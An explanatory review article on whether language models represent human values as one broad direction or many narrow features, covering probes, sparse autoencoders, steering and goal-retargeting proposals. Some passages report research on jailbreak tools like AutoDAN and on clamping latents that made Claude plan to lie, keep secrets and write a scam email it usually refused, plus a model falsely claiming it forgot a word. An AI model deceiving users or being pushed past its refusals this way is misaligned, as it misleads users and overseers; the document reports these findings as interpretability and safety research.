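# One Broad Feature or Many Narrow Ones: How Finely Language Models Represent Human Values

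## How a value could be found and edited inside a model

Large language models learn concepts from the text they train on, including moral ones. A model that can sort cruel acts from kind ones must have some internal state that differs between the two. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, would like to find the model's concept of human values and make it the model's goal. Whether that could work depends in part on granularity, or how broad or narrow the model's concepts of a value are. The model might hold one broad concept such as "harm", many narrow ones such as "poisoning" and "unfair dismissal", or both. No one has yet edited a model's goals in the full sense, so the evidence comes from reading models' internal states, adjusting those states while the models run, and retraining models on small sets of examples.

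### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, usually several thousand. This list is called an activation, and it can be treated as a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as a sentence being in French. Much of the research assumes that each feature varies along a direction in this space, so the more French the text is, the further its activation lies along the direction for French.

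In a three-dimensional example, poisoning might have the vector (3, 1, 0), theft (3, 0, 1) and unfair dismissal (3, −1, 0). Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. For poisoning and theft, the products add up to 9 and each vector has length √10, so the cosine is 0.9. For poisoning and unfair dismissal, it is 0.8. In a real model these cosines would be very high, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

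The three arrows point in similar directions because they share a first component of 3. Removing it leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0), so poisoning is now at a right angle to theft and points directly away from unfair dismissal. Effective rank is the number of dimensions needed to account for most of a set of directions. The squared lengths of the three arrows add up to 30, and the first dimension accounts for 27 of that, so the effective rank is one at a threshold of 90 percent, two at 95 percent and three at 99 percent. Whether the same arrows count as one concept or three therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

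### Two ways to get a direction

Researchers have to estimate the direction for "cruelty" from examples. One way is to train a probe, a linear classifier that computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the entries of an activation x plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights w until the result is positive for cruel scenes and negative for comparison scenes. The probe thus places a flat boundary between the two groups, and w is perpendicular to it. The other way is to take the difference in means, which is the average activation for the cruel scenes minus the average for the comparison scenes.

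The difference in means and a probe often give similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two on a Llama and a Qwen model and found average cosines of 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion. For honesty they were 0.94 and 0.80, with the lower figure in the model where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. The directions can differ because the methods measure different things. The difference in means is how activations move, on average, when the concept appears. It uses only the two group centres, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, while a probe uses every example to find the direction that best separates the groups. If a second feature partly overlaps with the one of interest, the probe will tilt away from the second feature to reduce interference. *The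 Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this fault in probes for truth, and reports that difference-in-means directions had more causal influence on the model's output.

A probe can classify its training examples accurately and still have the wrong direction. With thousands of dimensions and far fewer examples, some boundary will nearly always separate the examples that contain a concept from those that don't. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), probes perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts tested.

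With both methods, the comparison group also affects how broad a concept the researcher finds. Suppose scenes of poisoning have an average activation of (4, 1, 0) and breaches of etiquette (1, 0, 0). The difference is (3, 1, 0), which consists mostly of the component that all three harms share. Comparing poisoning with unfair dismissal, whose average is (4, −1, 0), instead gives (0, 2, 0), which has none of the shared component. The cosine between these two "poisoning directions" is only 0.32. Even in the same model, a researcher will tend to find a broader concept by contrasting a harm with something harmless than by contrasting it with another harm.

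In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five kinds of moral concern in moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They contrasted scenarios about one foundation with either scenarios about the other foundations or breaches of social convention. When they broke the resulting directions into finer parts, they used the contrast with convention so that the foundations would not interfere with one another.

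### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences in means find only what the researcher already thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, which has two halves.

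The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, one for each dictionary entry:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b_enc a learned vector of constants, and σ a function that removes negative values and leaves most of the list at zero. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and a latent is active on a token when its strength is above zero. The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂. Every latent i has its own direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to their strengths:

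x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ + b_dec

Training pushes down a loss with two main parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. S is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more latents fire or as they fire more strongly, and λ sets its weight. Some designs add another term, for example to revive latents that have stopped firing. After training, researchers work out what a latent stands for from the passages that activate it most. A latent may not match a feature that the model itself uses.

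A dictionary can have many more latents than the activation has entries. Leask and colleagues studied eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a model whose activations have 768 entries, and their dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. Dictionary size affects which latents an SAE learns, because the sparsity penalty favours rebuilding each activation from fewer latents. A small dictionary might rebuild the poisoning activation (3, 1, 0) from a "harm" latent along (1, 0, 0) at strength 3 and a "poison" latent along (0, 1, 0) at strength 1. A larger dictionary has room for a latent along (3, 1, 0) itself, which can rebuild the activation just as exactly on its own. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to represent them, but a dictionary with room for all nine combinations can use fewer latents at a time by giving "blue square"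 its own. The breadth of a latent therefore depends on the engineer's settings as well as the model. The sparsity penalty can also stop a broad latent from activating on cases that a narrow one covers, a fault known as feature absorption.

### Steering and projecting out

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's behavior by steering, which adds the direction to the model's activations while it runs. The activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength, which is negative to suppress the concept. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along each of the five foundations and had them answer a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted nearly in proportion to the strength. They also tried combining the directions of the ten SAE latents closest to each foundation, and in 17 of 20 combinations this moved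 the answers more than the single direction did. The directions therefore have a causal effect on the answers, but the effect lasts only as long as the steering, and a model that rates loyalty higher on a questionnaire has not necessarily changed what it wants.

Projecting a direction v out of an activation h removes the part of h that lies along v, replacing h with h − (h·v)v when v has length one. Projecting (1, 0, 0) out of the poisoning activation leaves (0, 1, 0), which removes the shared harm component but keeps the component specific to poisoning. Information about the targeted concept can also survive projection. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that in vision models it can remain in how the activation's entries vary together, where a linear probe misses it but a quadratic probe recovers it.

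### Retargeting the search

Granularity matters in practice because of a proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (August 2022), he argued that with good enough tools for reading models, one could "just retarget the search". An engineer would find the model's internal concept for the desired target, such as human values or what the user intends. She would then find the part of the model that searches for ways to reach goals, and rewire it or set its input so that the search targets that concept.

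The plan rests on two assumptions. The first is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that the structure of the world leads different minds to similar concepts, so that a trained model will learn a concept of human values or of some other suitable target. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search that can accept different goals, much as a route planner accepts different destinations. If both hold, Wentworth argued, retargeting the search solves the inner alignment problem, the danger that a system learns a goal other than the one its makers intended. People would still have to decide which goal to install, and he did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

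For this to work, the concept must exist in the model, the engineer must be able to tell where it begins and ends, and the search must be able to take it as a goal. The concept must also stay coherent if the model's picture of the world changes. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, a 2024 write-up of an attempt to locate goals in a small agent, adds that human values, or some pointer to them, probably have to be easy to express in the agent's own concepts. Wentworth himself had doubts about this. He wrote that finding the target would probably be less like searching through a set of concepts than like writing the target in the model's internal language, and he guessed that "user intention" would be easier to write than "human values". If he is right, the target may combine many concepts, which someone would have to choose.

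Retargeting was still Wentworth's plan at the end of 2025, when *The Plan − 2025 Update* named the theory of abstraction as the main bottleneck. A commenter there objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of the human mind and so come less naturally to an AI. Other critics doubted that a search process could be retargeted so easily. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* pointed out that the chess engine Stockfish gets its speed from shortcuts that work only for winning, so most of that machinery would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Another doubted that the method would work easily even on an adult human whose brain one could read and edit. Wentworth replied that it basically would, since people take on new and arbitrary tasks all the time and so must have some retargetable process in them.

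### How far experiments have got

The closest thing to a direct test comes from small agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. Eleven of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the cheese's location. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often drew the agent to a place the researchers chose, and editing all eleven channels worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the researchers had missed other parts of the network that tracked it. Even a goal as simple as a location was represented in several places. A later study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), added probe directions to the activations of a box-pushing agent and made it form a different plan.

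*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a June 2025 post that started from Wentworth's proposal, got a more discouraging result in a richer game, a two-dimensional world resembling Minecraft. Probes predicted the agent's next achievement no better from its activations than from the raw game state, and steering with them did not change what it pursued. Transplanting weights did change what it pursued. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as killing cows, and moved the most-changed weights (between 500 and 50,000 out of five million) back into the original, which then did as well on the new task as the retrained copy. But each set of weights was specific to one goal, and the post found no common place in the network where an arbitrary goal could be inserted.

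Robot models take their goals from written instructions, which makes it clearer where to edit. Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, replaced the SAE latents of one goal word with those of another without changing the instruction. In the best case, a simulated robot told to fetch the bowl on the stove fetched the one on the cabinet in 20 of 20 runs. The edit required a combination of latents. In 39 of 40 attempts to remove a single latent, the robot still succeeded at its original task at least 80 percent of the time. A plain difference in means at double strength redirected the robot in 8 to 10 of 10 runs, so the SAE was not essential. Edits to the goal word worked only in the first few layers. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that the same robot model represents its goal as one direction shared across the words of the instruction. Another model, SmolVLA,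 represents it separately at each word position, and a single averaged direction failed at every strength in that model. These edits restored goals that the robots could already execute.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established way to tell what goals a language model has. The most detailed attempt so far is *Goal Encoding in LLMs* by Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), who gave a coding model lists of small tasks, such as checking for palindromes. They traced the next task to a sparse set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they swapped what 250 of these heads read from the task description, the model wrote code for the substituted task about 94 percent of the time, even in a different programming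 language. They had to keep the swap in place for every later token. Their evidence suggests that the model frequently rereads its goal from the prompt and compares it with the work done so far, rather than storing the goal and carrying it forward. An engineer who wants to retarget a model by installing a lasting value may therefore find no fixed place to write it.

A square in a maze, a bowl on a cabinet and a test for palindromes are all concrete goals. An engineer who wanted to make the same kind of edit with human values would first have to decide what to install. She might have a probe for "good", difference-in-means directions for "harm" and "cruelty", and a sparse autoencoder with thousands of latents that fire on different kinds of wrongdoing. If she had to pick one target, she would have to choose between "good", "harm", "cruelty" and the whole list of latents.

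## The view that one broad direction carries the value

On the unified view, a single direction for "good", or for "harm" with its sign reversed, is enough to represent a model's values. This would make it easiest for an engineer to choose a target. A model has to judge a huge variety of cases with limited room to represent them. One summary of how good or bad something is would be useful in every case, so training should lead the model to form and reuse it. Some psychologists similarly hold that all human moral judgements rest on perceived harm.

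Wentworth gave an early version of the economy argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but nothing in it corresponds simply to "tree". Neural networks trained to make predictions often do have something simple for "tree", such as one neuron or one direction. Wentworth argued that a real network can't pass around all the low-level detail, so it keeps summaries of whatever matters at a distance. He gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of such systems would develop a "simple embedding" of human values, which researchers might find and use as a target. He doubted that it would be as simple as one neuron, and he thought researchers might fail to recognise it because nobody knew what kind of object to look for. A simple embedding doesn't have to be a single direction either, though a direction is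 the easiest kind to look for.

In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), the AI safety researcher known as davidad made the stronger claim that frontier models came to grasp what it means to be good at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. His reason is again efficiency. He thinks that in practice, the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them into something more coherent. Gabriel Alfour, who took the other side, replied that neither people nor models have found a natural abstraction of good, and that models give contradictory answers about good policies depending on the prompt. Davidad agreed that models do not robustly act on the concept. Both argued from models' behaviour and conversations with them, and neither had measured a direction inside a model.

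Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, suggested a version of the unified view after an experiment in which training on insecure code made models misbehave in many other ways. Clark (2025), in *Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is good news!*, reposted his reaction, which was that good things might be getting tangled up with each other as a "central preference vector". A page on the website for his later book with Nate Soares, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, is less enthusiastic. It calls the finding a minor positive update but gives reasons to doubt that a superintelligence pushing hard along the "goodness" direction would do good. Many things correlate with goodness but sometimes diverge from it, so the direction might, for example, put too much weight on social consensus. The page also argues that a model can have a concept of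 goodness without being driven by it. That objection applies equally to a target made of many narrow concepts.

The unified view also appeals for practical reasons. Researchers can find a single direction with one set of contrasting examples, use it to compute one score to compare with human judgements, and add or remove it as one vector. They have already tried most of this on a model much smaller than today's.

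### The moral direction

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a "moral direction" in BERT, an early language model from Google. They used a version that represents a whole sentence as one vector, called a sentence embedding. They put each of 54 verbs into ten templates to form questions such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the ten embeddings for each verb. They then used principal component analysis to find the line along which these averages varied most. It ran from "kill" and "murder" at one end to "congratulate" and "welcome" at the other, with "dream" and "go" near the middle. They used a phrase's position along this line as its moral score.

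The scores agreed fairly well with people's judgments. They correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students to questions about the same kinds of action, and at 0.79 with those of 234 online workers. The direction also reflected some context that the 54 verbs did not contain. On a scale from −1 to 1, killing people scored −1.0 and killing time 0.4, while helping scored 0.5 and helping a thief −0.2. But eating meat scored −0.6, almost as low as eating humans at −0.7, although most of the online workers approved of it. In a test on 966 pairs of similar statements, the direction correctly distinguished the acceptable statement from the unacceptable one 84 percent of the time.

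They also used the score to filter the output of another model, GPT-2, by removing any candidate next word that would have lowered the text's score below a threshold. On prompts that already leaned toxic, the chance that at least one of ten continuations was toxic fell from 71 to 31 percent. The single axis was useful for filtering, but it was in BERT, and the filter changed nothing inside GPT-2.

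The first component accounted for only 25.64 percent of the variation between the verbs, compared with an average of 14.73 percent for randomly chosen sets of verbs. The researchers had also used scores from an earlier method to pick verbs that spanned good, neutral and bad. They still had grounds for calling the first component the moral direction, since the other leading components did not track the human ratings well. With a different sentence encoder, however, the first two components accounted for 12 and 8 percent, and no single direction stood out.

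Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the method in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. With models they had trained to produce sentence embeddings, the correlation with human ratings was between 0.74 and 0.86 in every language. When they averaged the token activations of models without that training, most correlations were weak and several were negative, although a Chinese model reached 0.70. The extra training on sentences may therefore account for much of the moral axis's agreement with human ratings.

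The scores depended heavily on single words. An English model rated "Traitors like you!" as positive, probably because of "like you". A multilingual model rated the German for "pure poison" as positive, probably because the German word for poison is "Gift". Hämmerl and colleagues also gave the models a moral foundations questionnaire, after removing "not" and "never" from some statements because models handle negation badly. None of the models matched the relative importance people give to the five foundations. The researchers describe a single axis as a simplistic model of morality.

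### Fifty-five kinds of harm

A more direct test is to find many narrow directions separately and see whether they are the same. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, did this for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including racial hate, employment scams, weapons and data theft. They used ten harmful prompts for each kind, taken from a published dataset, and the same ten harmless prompts for all 55, taken from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They trained a separate probe for each kind at each layer, on the output of the attention heads at every token. The probes were right about 90 percent of the time on held-out data.

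Each probe has a weight vector w, so every layer has 55 of them. The researchers put these vectors side by side in a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition. This finds the line through the origin that lies closest to all the vectors, then the next best line at a right angle, and so on. The square of each singular value σ is the total squared length of the vectors along that line, also called its energy. At a threshold τ, the effective rank K is then:

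K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

In every layer except the second-to-last, a single direction held at least 95 percent of the energy of 55 separately trained probes (rank K = 1 at threshold τ = 0.95). Shah and colleagues call this the dominant direction. In a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank also fell to 1, but only at lower thresholds.

This figure can't be compared with the 26 percent for the moral direction. Principal component analysis subtracts the average of the points before fitting lines to them, while decomposing the raw probe weights keeps the average, which includes anything common to all 55 directions.

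A short calculation gives an idea of how similar the 55 directions must be. Take k directions of length one, and suppose that every pair has the same positive cosine c. Add them all up. The dot product of any one direction with the sum is 1 + (k − 1)c, because it gets 1 from itself and c from each of the others. The squared length of the sum is k times that amount. The squared length of each direction along the line of the sum is therefore

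[1 + (k − 1)c]² / (k[1 + (k − 1)c]) = [1 + (k − 1)c] / k

Each direction has a squared length of one, so this is also the first component's share of the energy. For 55 directions, the share is about 2 percent if they are all at right angles to each other, 51 percent if c is 0.5, and 90 percent if c is 0.9. To reach 95 percent, c has to be about 0.95. If the cosines vary, their mean can be a little lower and still give 95 percent, but not below about 0.90 as long as all the directions point the same way along the line. Probes with larger weights count for more in the decomposition, so the formula is only a guide to the real vectors.

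The probes for weapons and tax planning have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so they point in almost the same direction. On the unified view, the obvious explanation is that the model uses one concept of harm for both. But both probes were trained against the same ten harmless prompts, so they might instead have learned whatever separates the harmful questions from those prompts. The decomposition would look the same either way.

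The words that score highest on the probes are inconclusive evidence for a shared direction. Shah and colleagues ran some of the probes on 300 prompts from another dataset and listed the ten highest-scoring words for each. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten words. That fits a shared direction, but the nine included "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "precise", and only "security" had any clear link to harm. The researchers also found false alarms caused by single words, such as a score of 0.92 for "weapons" in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives.

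### Removing and steering the dominant direction

If the model relies on the dominant direction, changing it should affect the model's behavior. Shah and colleagues first projected it out of the activations at five layers, and separately projected out all 55 directions. They then gave the model 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, had another model judge whether the answers were safe, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

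| Removed | Llama: safe answers | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: safe answers | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 55% | 92% | 61% |
| Dominant direction | 91% | 60% | 92% | 62% |
| All 55 directions | 91% | 51% | 94% | 63% |

Removing one direction had about the same effect on safety as removing 55, which Shah and colleagues take as support for a low-rank picture. But the effect was at most two answers in a hundred, so there was very little to compare. Safety also rose slightly, which is a bit odd if the model uses the direction to recognise harm, since a model that could no longer recognise a harmful request should refuse it less often.

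Steering had a much larger effect. It subtracts the dominant direction from each activation at a chosen strength, then rescales the activation to its original length. With strong enough steering, Llama gave safe answers to all 100 requests, and its MMLU score dropped slightly. AutoDAN is a program that keeps rewriting a harmful prompt until it gets past a model's defences. Steering cut its success rate against Llama from 94 to 50 percent. In Qwen, steering greatly reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench, but AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without it.

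So steering along the dominant direction is an effective way to control Llama's behaviour, at least in the attention outputs. The researchers also steered the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, but safety there varied widely with the steering strength and did not consistently improve. A strong effect from steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to judge harm. Many directions will change what a model writes if its activations are pushed far enough along them, and a useless answer would still be scored as safe.

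### Harm outside the training prompts

If the probes detect a general concept of harm, they should also work on harmful requests they have never seen. Shah and colleagues tested this with 100 school maths problems and 100 requests from HarmBench, a different set of harmful prompts. They counted a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Average accuracy fell to 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This is low for a test that should have been easy, since harmful requests look very different from maths problems and a single probe was enough to flag one. The middle layers did better, while the earliest and latest layers tended to classify harmful requests as safe. The probes missed even more harmful requests in Qwen.

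The 55 directions also did not contain all the information about harm. The researchers projected each probe's direction out of the activations and trained a new probe for the same harm on what was left. The new probes averaged about 87 percent accuracy in Llama, against 90 percent for the originals, and accuracy in Qwen did not drop. An edit to the original direction would therefore leave plenty of information that the model could still use to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The new directions were also similar to each other. Their effective rank was one in every Llama layer at a threshold of 84 percent, which by the formula above implies a mean cosine of about 0.84. Llama seems to have at least two broad directions that separate these harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

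Ten prompts per harm may be too few to find the right direction. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, used far more data. They learned one harm direction per layer from the difference in group means, corrected for the spread within each group. Directions learned from different parts of the data had cosines above 0.97 with each other. They also built a detector that tracks how far each prompt moves along these directions from layer to layer. Across four model families, its average F1 score on eight benchmarks ranged from 84.7 to 89.3 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

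That is much better than 0.65, though the measures differ, and it suggests that a broad harm direction can carry over to new datasets. The result is less impressive given that the detector for the model OLMo2 still scored 79.9 with random directions, compared with 89.3 with the learned ones. The detector also did worse on some kinds of harm than others. Attempts to trick a model into helping with something dangerous moved steadily along the harm direction from about layer 7, while social stereotypes began to register only around layer 19 and rose unevenly after that. Mohammad and Bayazıt think the direction separating explicit harm from harmless text fits these diffuse harms poorly, and suggest using several directions for them.

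## The view that values are spread over many narrow features

On the fragmented view, a model has separate concepts for cruelty, betrayal, cheating, disrespect and much else, and no single concept of good or harm could stand in for them. An engineer who wanted to install human values would need a long list of such concepts. The argument starts from how people talk. They usually call an act cowardly, sleazy or unfair rather than just "bad", and each word fits only some wrongs. Keeping these differences helps a model that learns by predicting text. After a sentence about an officer who sells his army's plans to the enemy, "traitor" is a more likely word than "bully", although both words condemn. A model that kept only a score for how bad the act was could not predict which of the two comes next.

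According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Random directions in a large model nearly always meet this condition, so there is plenty of space as long as only a few features are active at once. A model therefore has room for separate directions for poisoning and unfair dismissal, which counters the argument from defenders of the unified view that limited room makes a summary necessary. The model might also have a broad direction for harm, which the argument from prediction does not rule out.

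Yu and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in their study of moral foundations. They reason that a model trained on language alone might pick up the structure of human morality, because people pass on moral norms largely through language. They conclude that models separate moral content into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions" rather than placing it on one scale of harm.

### Feature splitting

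Earlier work on sparse autoencoders at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a reason to expect narrow features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model. They introduced the idea of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary.

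Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that is now several generations old. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE became two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. The new latents pointed in similar directions to the old one but stood for more specific things. Some latents in the larger SAEs, such as a group for earthquakes, did not come from a split and had no counterpart in the smallest SAE.

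If "harm" splits the way "San Francisco" does, a small dictionary will have one latent for harm in general, and a large one will have separate latents for poisoning, theft and unfair dismissal. On the fragmented view, the large dictionary is closer to the truth, and the small one merged these concepts because it had too few latents to separate them. But the sparsity penalty also favours giving common combinations their own latent, as in the "blue square" example, so splitting alone doesn't show that the model itself uses the narrow concepts.

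Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had a latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, so the threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. A kind of wrongdoing mentioned once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. An engineer who relied on such a dictionary would find the common vices but miss the rare ones. The model could still represent a rare vice by combining several common latents, but then the engineer would have no single latent to edit.

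### Separate latents for deception, bias and danger

Templeton and colleagues also searched for safety-related latents, mostly by writing prompts about a topic and checking which latents fired most strongly. They found separate latents for manipulation, secrecy, biding one's time, and treacherous turns, in which someone cooperates until betrayal benefits them. Others responded to hatred and slurs, awareness of gender bias in professions, flattery, sarcastic praise, scam emails, biological weapons, and backdoors in computer code. Some of these latents distinguish closely related ideas. The one for treacherous turns fired on text about companies that change the terms once a deal is complete, while the one for biding time fired on text about characters waiting for revenge.

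The researchers then clamped some of these latents, which means holding a latent at a chosen strength while the model runs. When they clamped a latent for secrecy at five times its highest observed strength, Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. When they clamped one for scam emails at ten times its highest observed strength, Claude wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write. These strengths are well beyond what the latents reach on ordinary text, so the results are better evidence of what the latents can do than of what they usually do. In another test, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. Clamping either a latent for internal conflict or one for openness and honesty made it admit that it couldn't forget.

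The researchers also found a latent for harm in general, which fired on drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When the model refused to tell a user how to make methamphetamine, they estimated how much each latent contributed to the model continuing its answer with "cannot". The general harm latent had the largest estimated contribution. This is some evidence against a strict version of the fragmented view, but it comes from only one prompt.

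Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring much from their catalogue of features, because a model that has read about lies will have a concept of lying even if it never lies. They also worried that features might split messily, so that another dictionary could group the fine-grained concepts around dishonesty differently, though they had no evidence that this had misled them.

### Moral foundations in 14 models

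The safety catalogue contained whatever the researchers searched for. Yu and colleagues instead looked in every model for each of the five moral foundations, a ready-made list of moral concerns. The first version of their study, from January 2026, covered two models. A revision later that year covered 14, counting seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models both before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor (a base model) into an assistant.

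They built a direction for each foundation from vignettes, one-sentence scenarios that psychologists use in experiments. One vignette about care describes a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. A language model wrote more in the same style until each foundation had over 200, and experts reviewed them. A similar number of scenarios about social conventions served as the comparison group. At each layer, the foundation vector v is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, scaled to length one.

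The vectors probably don't just measure negative wording. The loyalty vignettes were more positive in tone than the convention vignettes, and the authority vignettes were more negative.

The researchers then tried the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. A post's score is its activation projected onto the vector, v·h. If the vector for care works, posts about care should score higher than non-moral posts. The size of the gap is

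separation = W₁ / σ

where W₁ is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other, and σ is the standard deviation within the groups. For each model and foundation, they reported the layer with the largest separation in the expected direction.

All 35 pairs of base model and foundation showed some separation, from 0.16 to 0.71, with the highest for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B. Across the seven base models, authority had the highest median, at 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, at 0.24. Base models are trained only to predict text, so the separation fits the claim that this training is enough for a model to pick up moral distinctions.

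The separations are small, however. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a separation of 0.39 leaves them overlapping by about 85 percent. In the median base model, a random post about authority scored above a random non-moral post 61 percent of the time, and a random post about loyalty did so 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Choosing the best layer on the same posts also somewhat inflates the numbers. Since each score compares one foundation with non-moral text, a single "moral" direction could in principle produce all five separations.

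Yu and colleagues also ran a better test of the fragmented view, using directions that contrast one foundation with another. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, but loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14, with separations between 0.06 and 0.27. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the separation was 0.82 between sanctity and authority and only 0.07 between loyalty and authority. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although moral foundations theory usually groups it with care. The models seem to have roughly three clusters: care, sanctity, and a mixture of the other three. That is still more than one, but an engineer who assumed that a model divides morality the way psychologists do would choose some targets badly.

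Post-training changed the separations differently in each family. It raised the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but lowered all five in Qwen2.5-7B by between 0.09 and 0.34. In Llama-3.1-70B, no separation changed by more than 0.14. The directions also became more consistent in the Llama models. In the 8B model, averaged across the foundations, posts about a foundation scored below the non-moral posts at 33 percent of layers before post-training and 4 percent after. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires existing moral structure rather than creating it.

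### The parts of care

The five foundations are fairly broad, so Yu and colleagues looked for narrower concepts inside them. They had suitable SAEs for four of the models. At every fourth layer, they picked the ten latents whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to each foundation vector. They then ran 50,000 web documents through the model and had GPT-5.1 describe what was common to the passages that most activated each latent. Five experts in moral foundations theory checked the descriptions that matched a latent to a foundation and corrected about 8 percent of cases.

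According to the study, care in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct divides into latents for physical suffering and latents for emotional distress. The example for physical suffering is convincing, since the latent responded to graphic descriptions of atrocities and painful deaths, including an account of a parasite that kills rabbits. The example for emotional distress is doubtful, because the study's table labels the same latent "organizational management systems, methods, and processes" and assigns it to authority. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct provides a better example of care dividing, with one latent that fired on condemnations of bullying and coercion and another that fired on definitions of empathy and compassion.

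Many of the other latents had little to do with morality. Those under care included one for low-calorie food, and those under authority included one for mentions of assistants and their job titles. The researchers found no latent they could confidently match to loyalty, which they attribute to the small sample of documents. The broad vectors do seem to break into narrower parts, but many of these are topics that come up alongside a moral concern, such as disasters, child health and government. Editing all ten latents closest to care would also edit some of those topics.

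### Steering with one vector or ten latents

Yu and colleagues steered the models on the moral questionnaire by adding each foundation vector at the end of an item, at seven strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 times the typical length of an activation at that layer. They scored the answer as the average rating from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave to each option. They then looked for the layer with the steepest response among those where a straight line accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation. Only two of the 70 pairs of foundation and model had no such layer. These were care and authority in the post-trained Qwen3-30B.

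The responses were regular but not very large. The slope for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.41 before post-training and 1.42 after it, so the strongest push would move a rating by about 0.08 of a point before and 0.28 after. Post-training also made Mistral-7B much easier to steer, but the Qwen base models responded two to four times as strongly as their post-trained versions. Each score was for the foundation that matched the vector, so a straight line for care doesn't mean that the model's loyalty ratings stayed the same.

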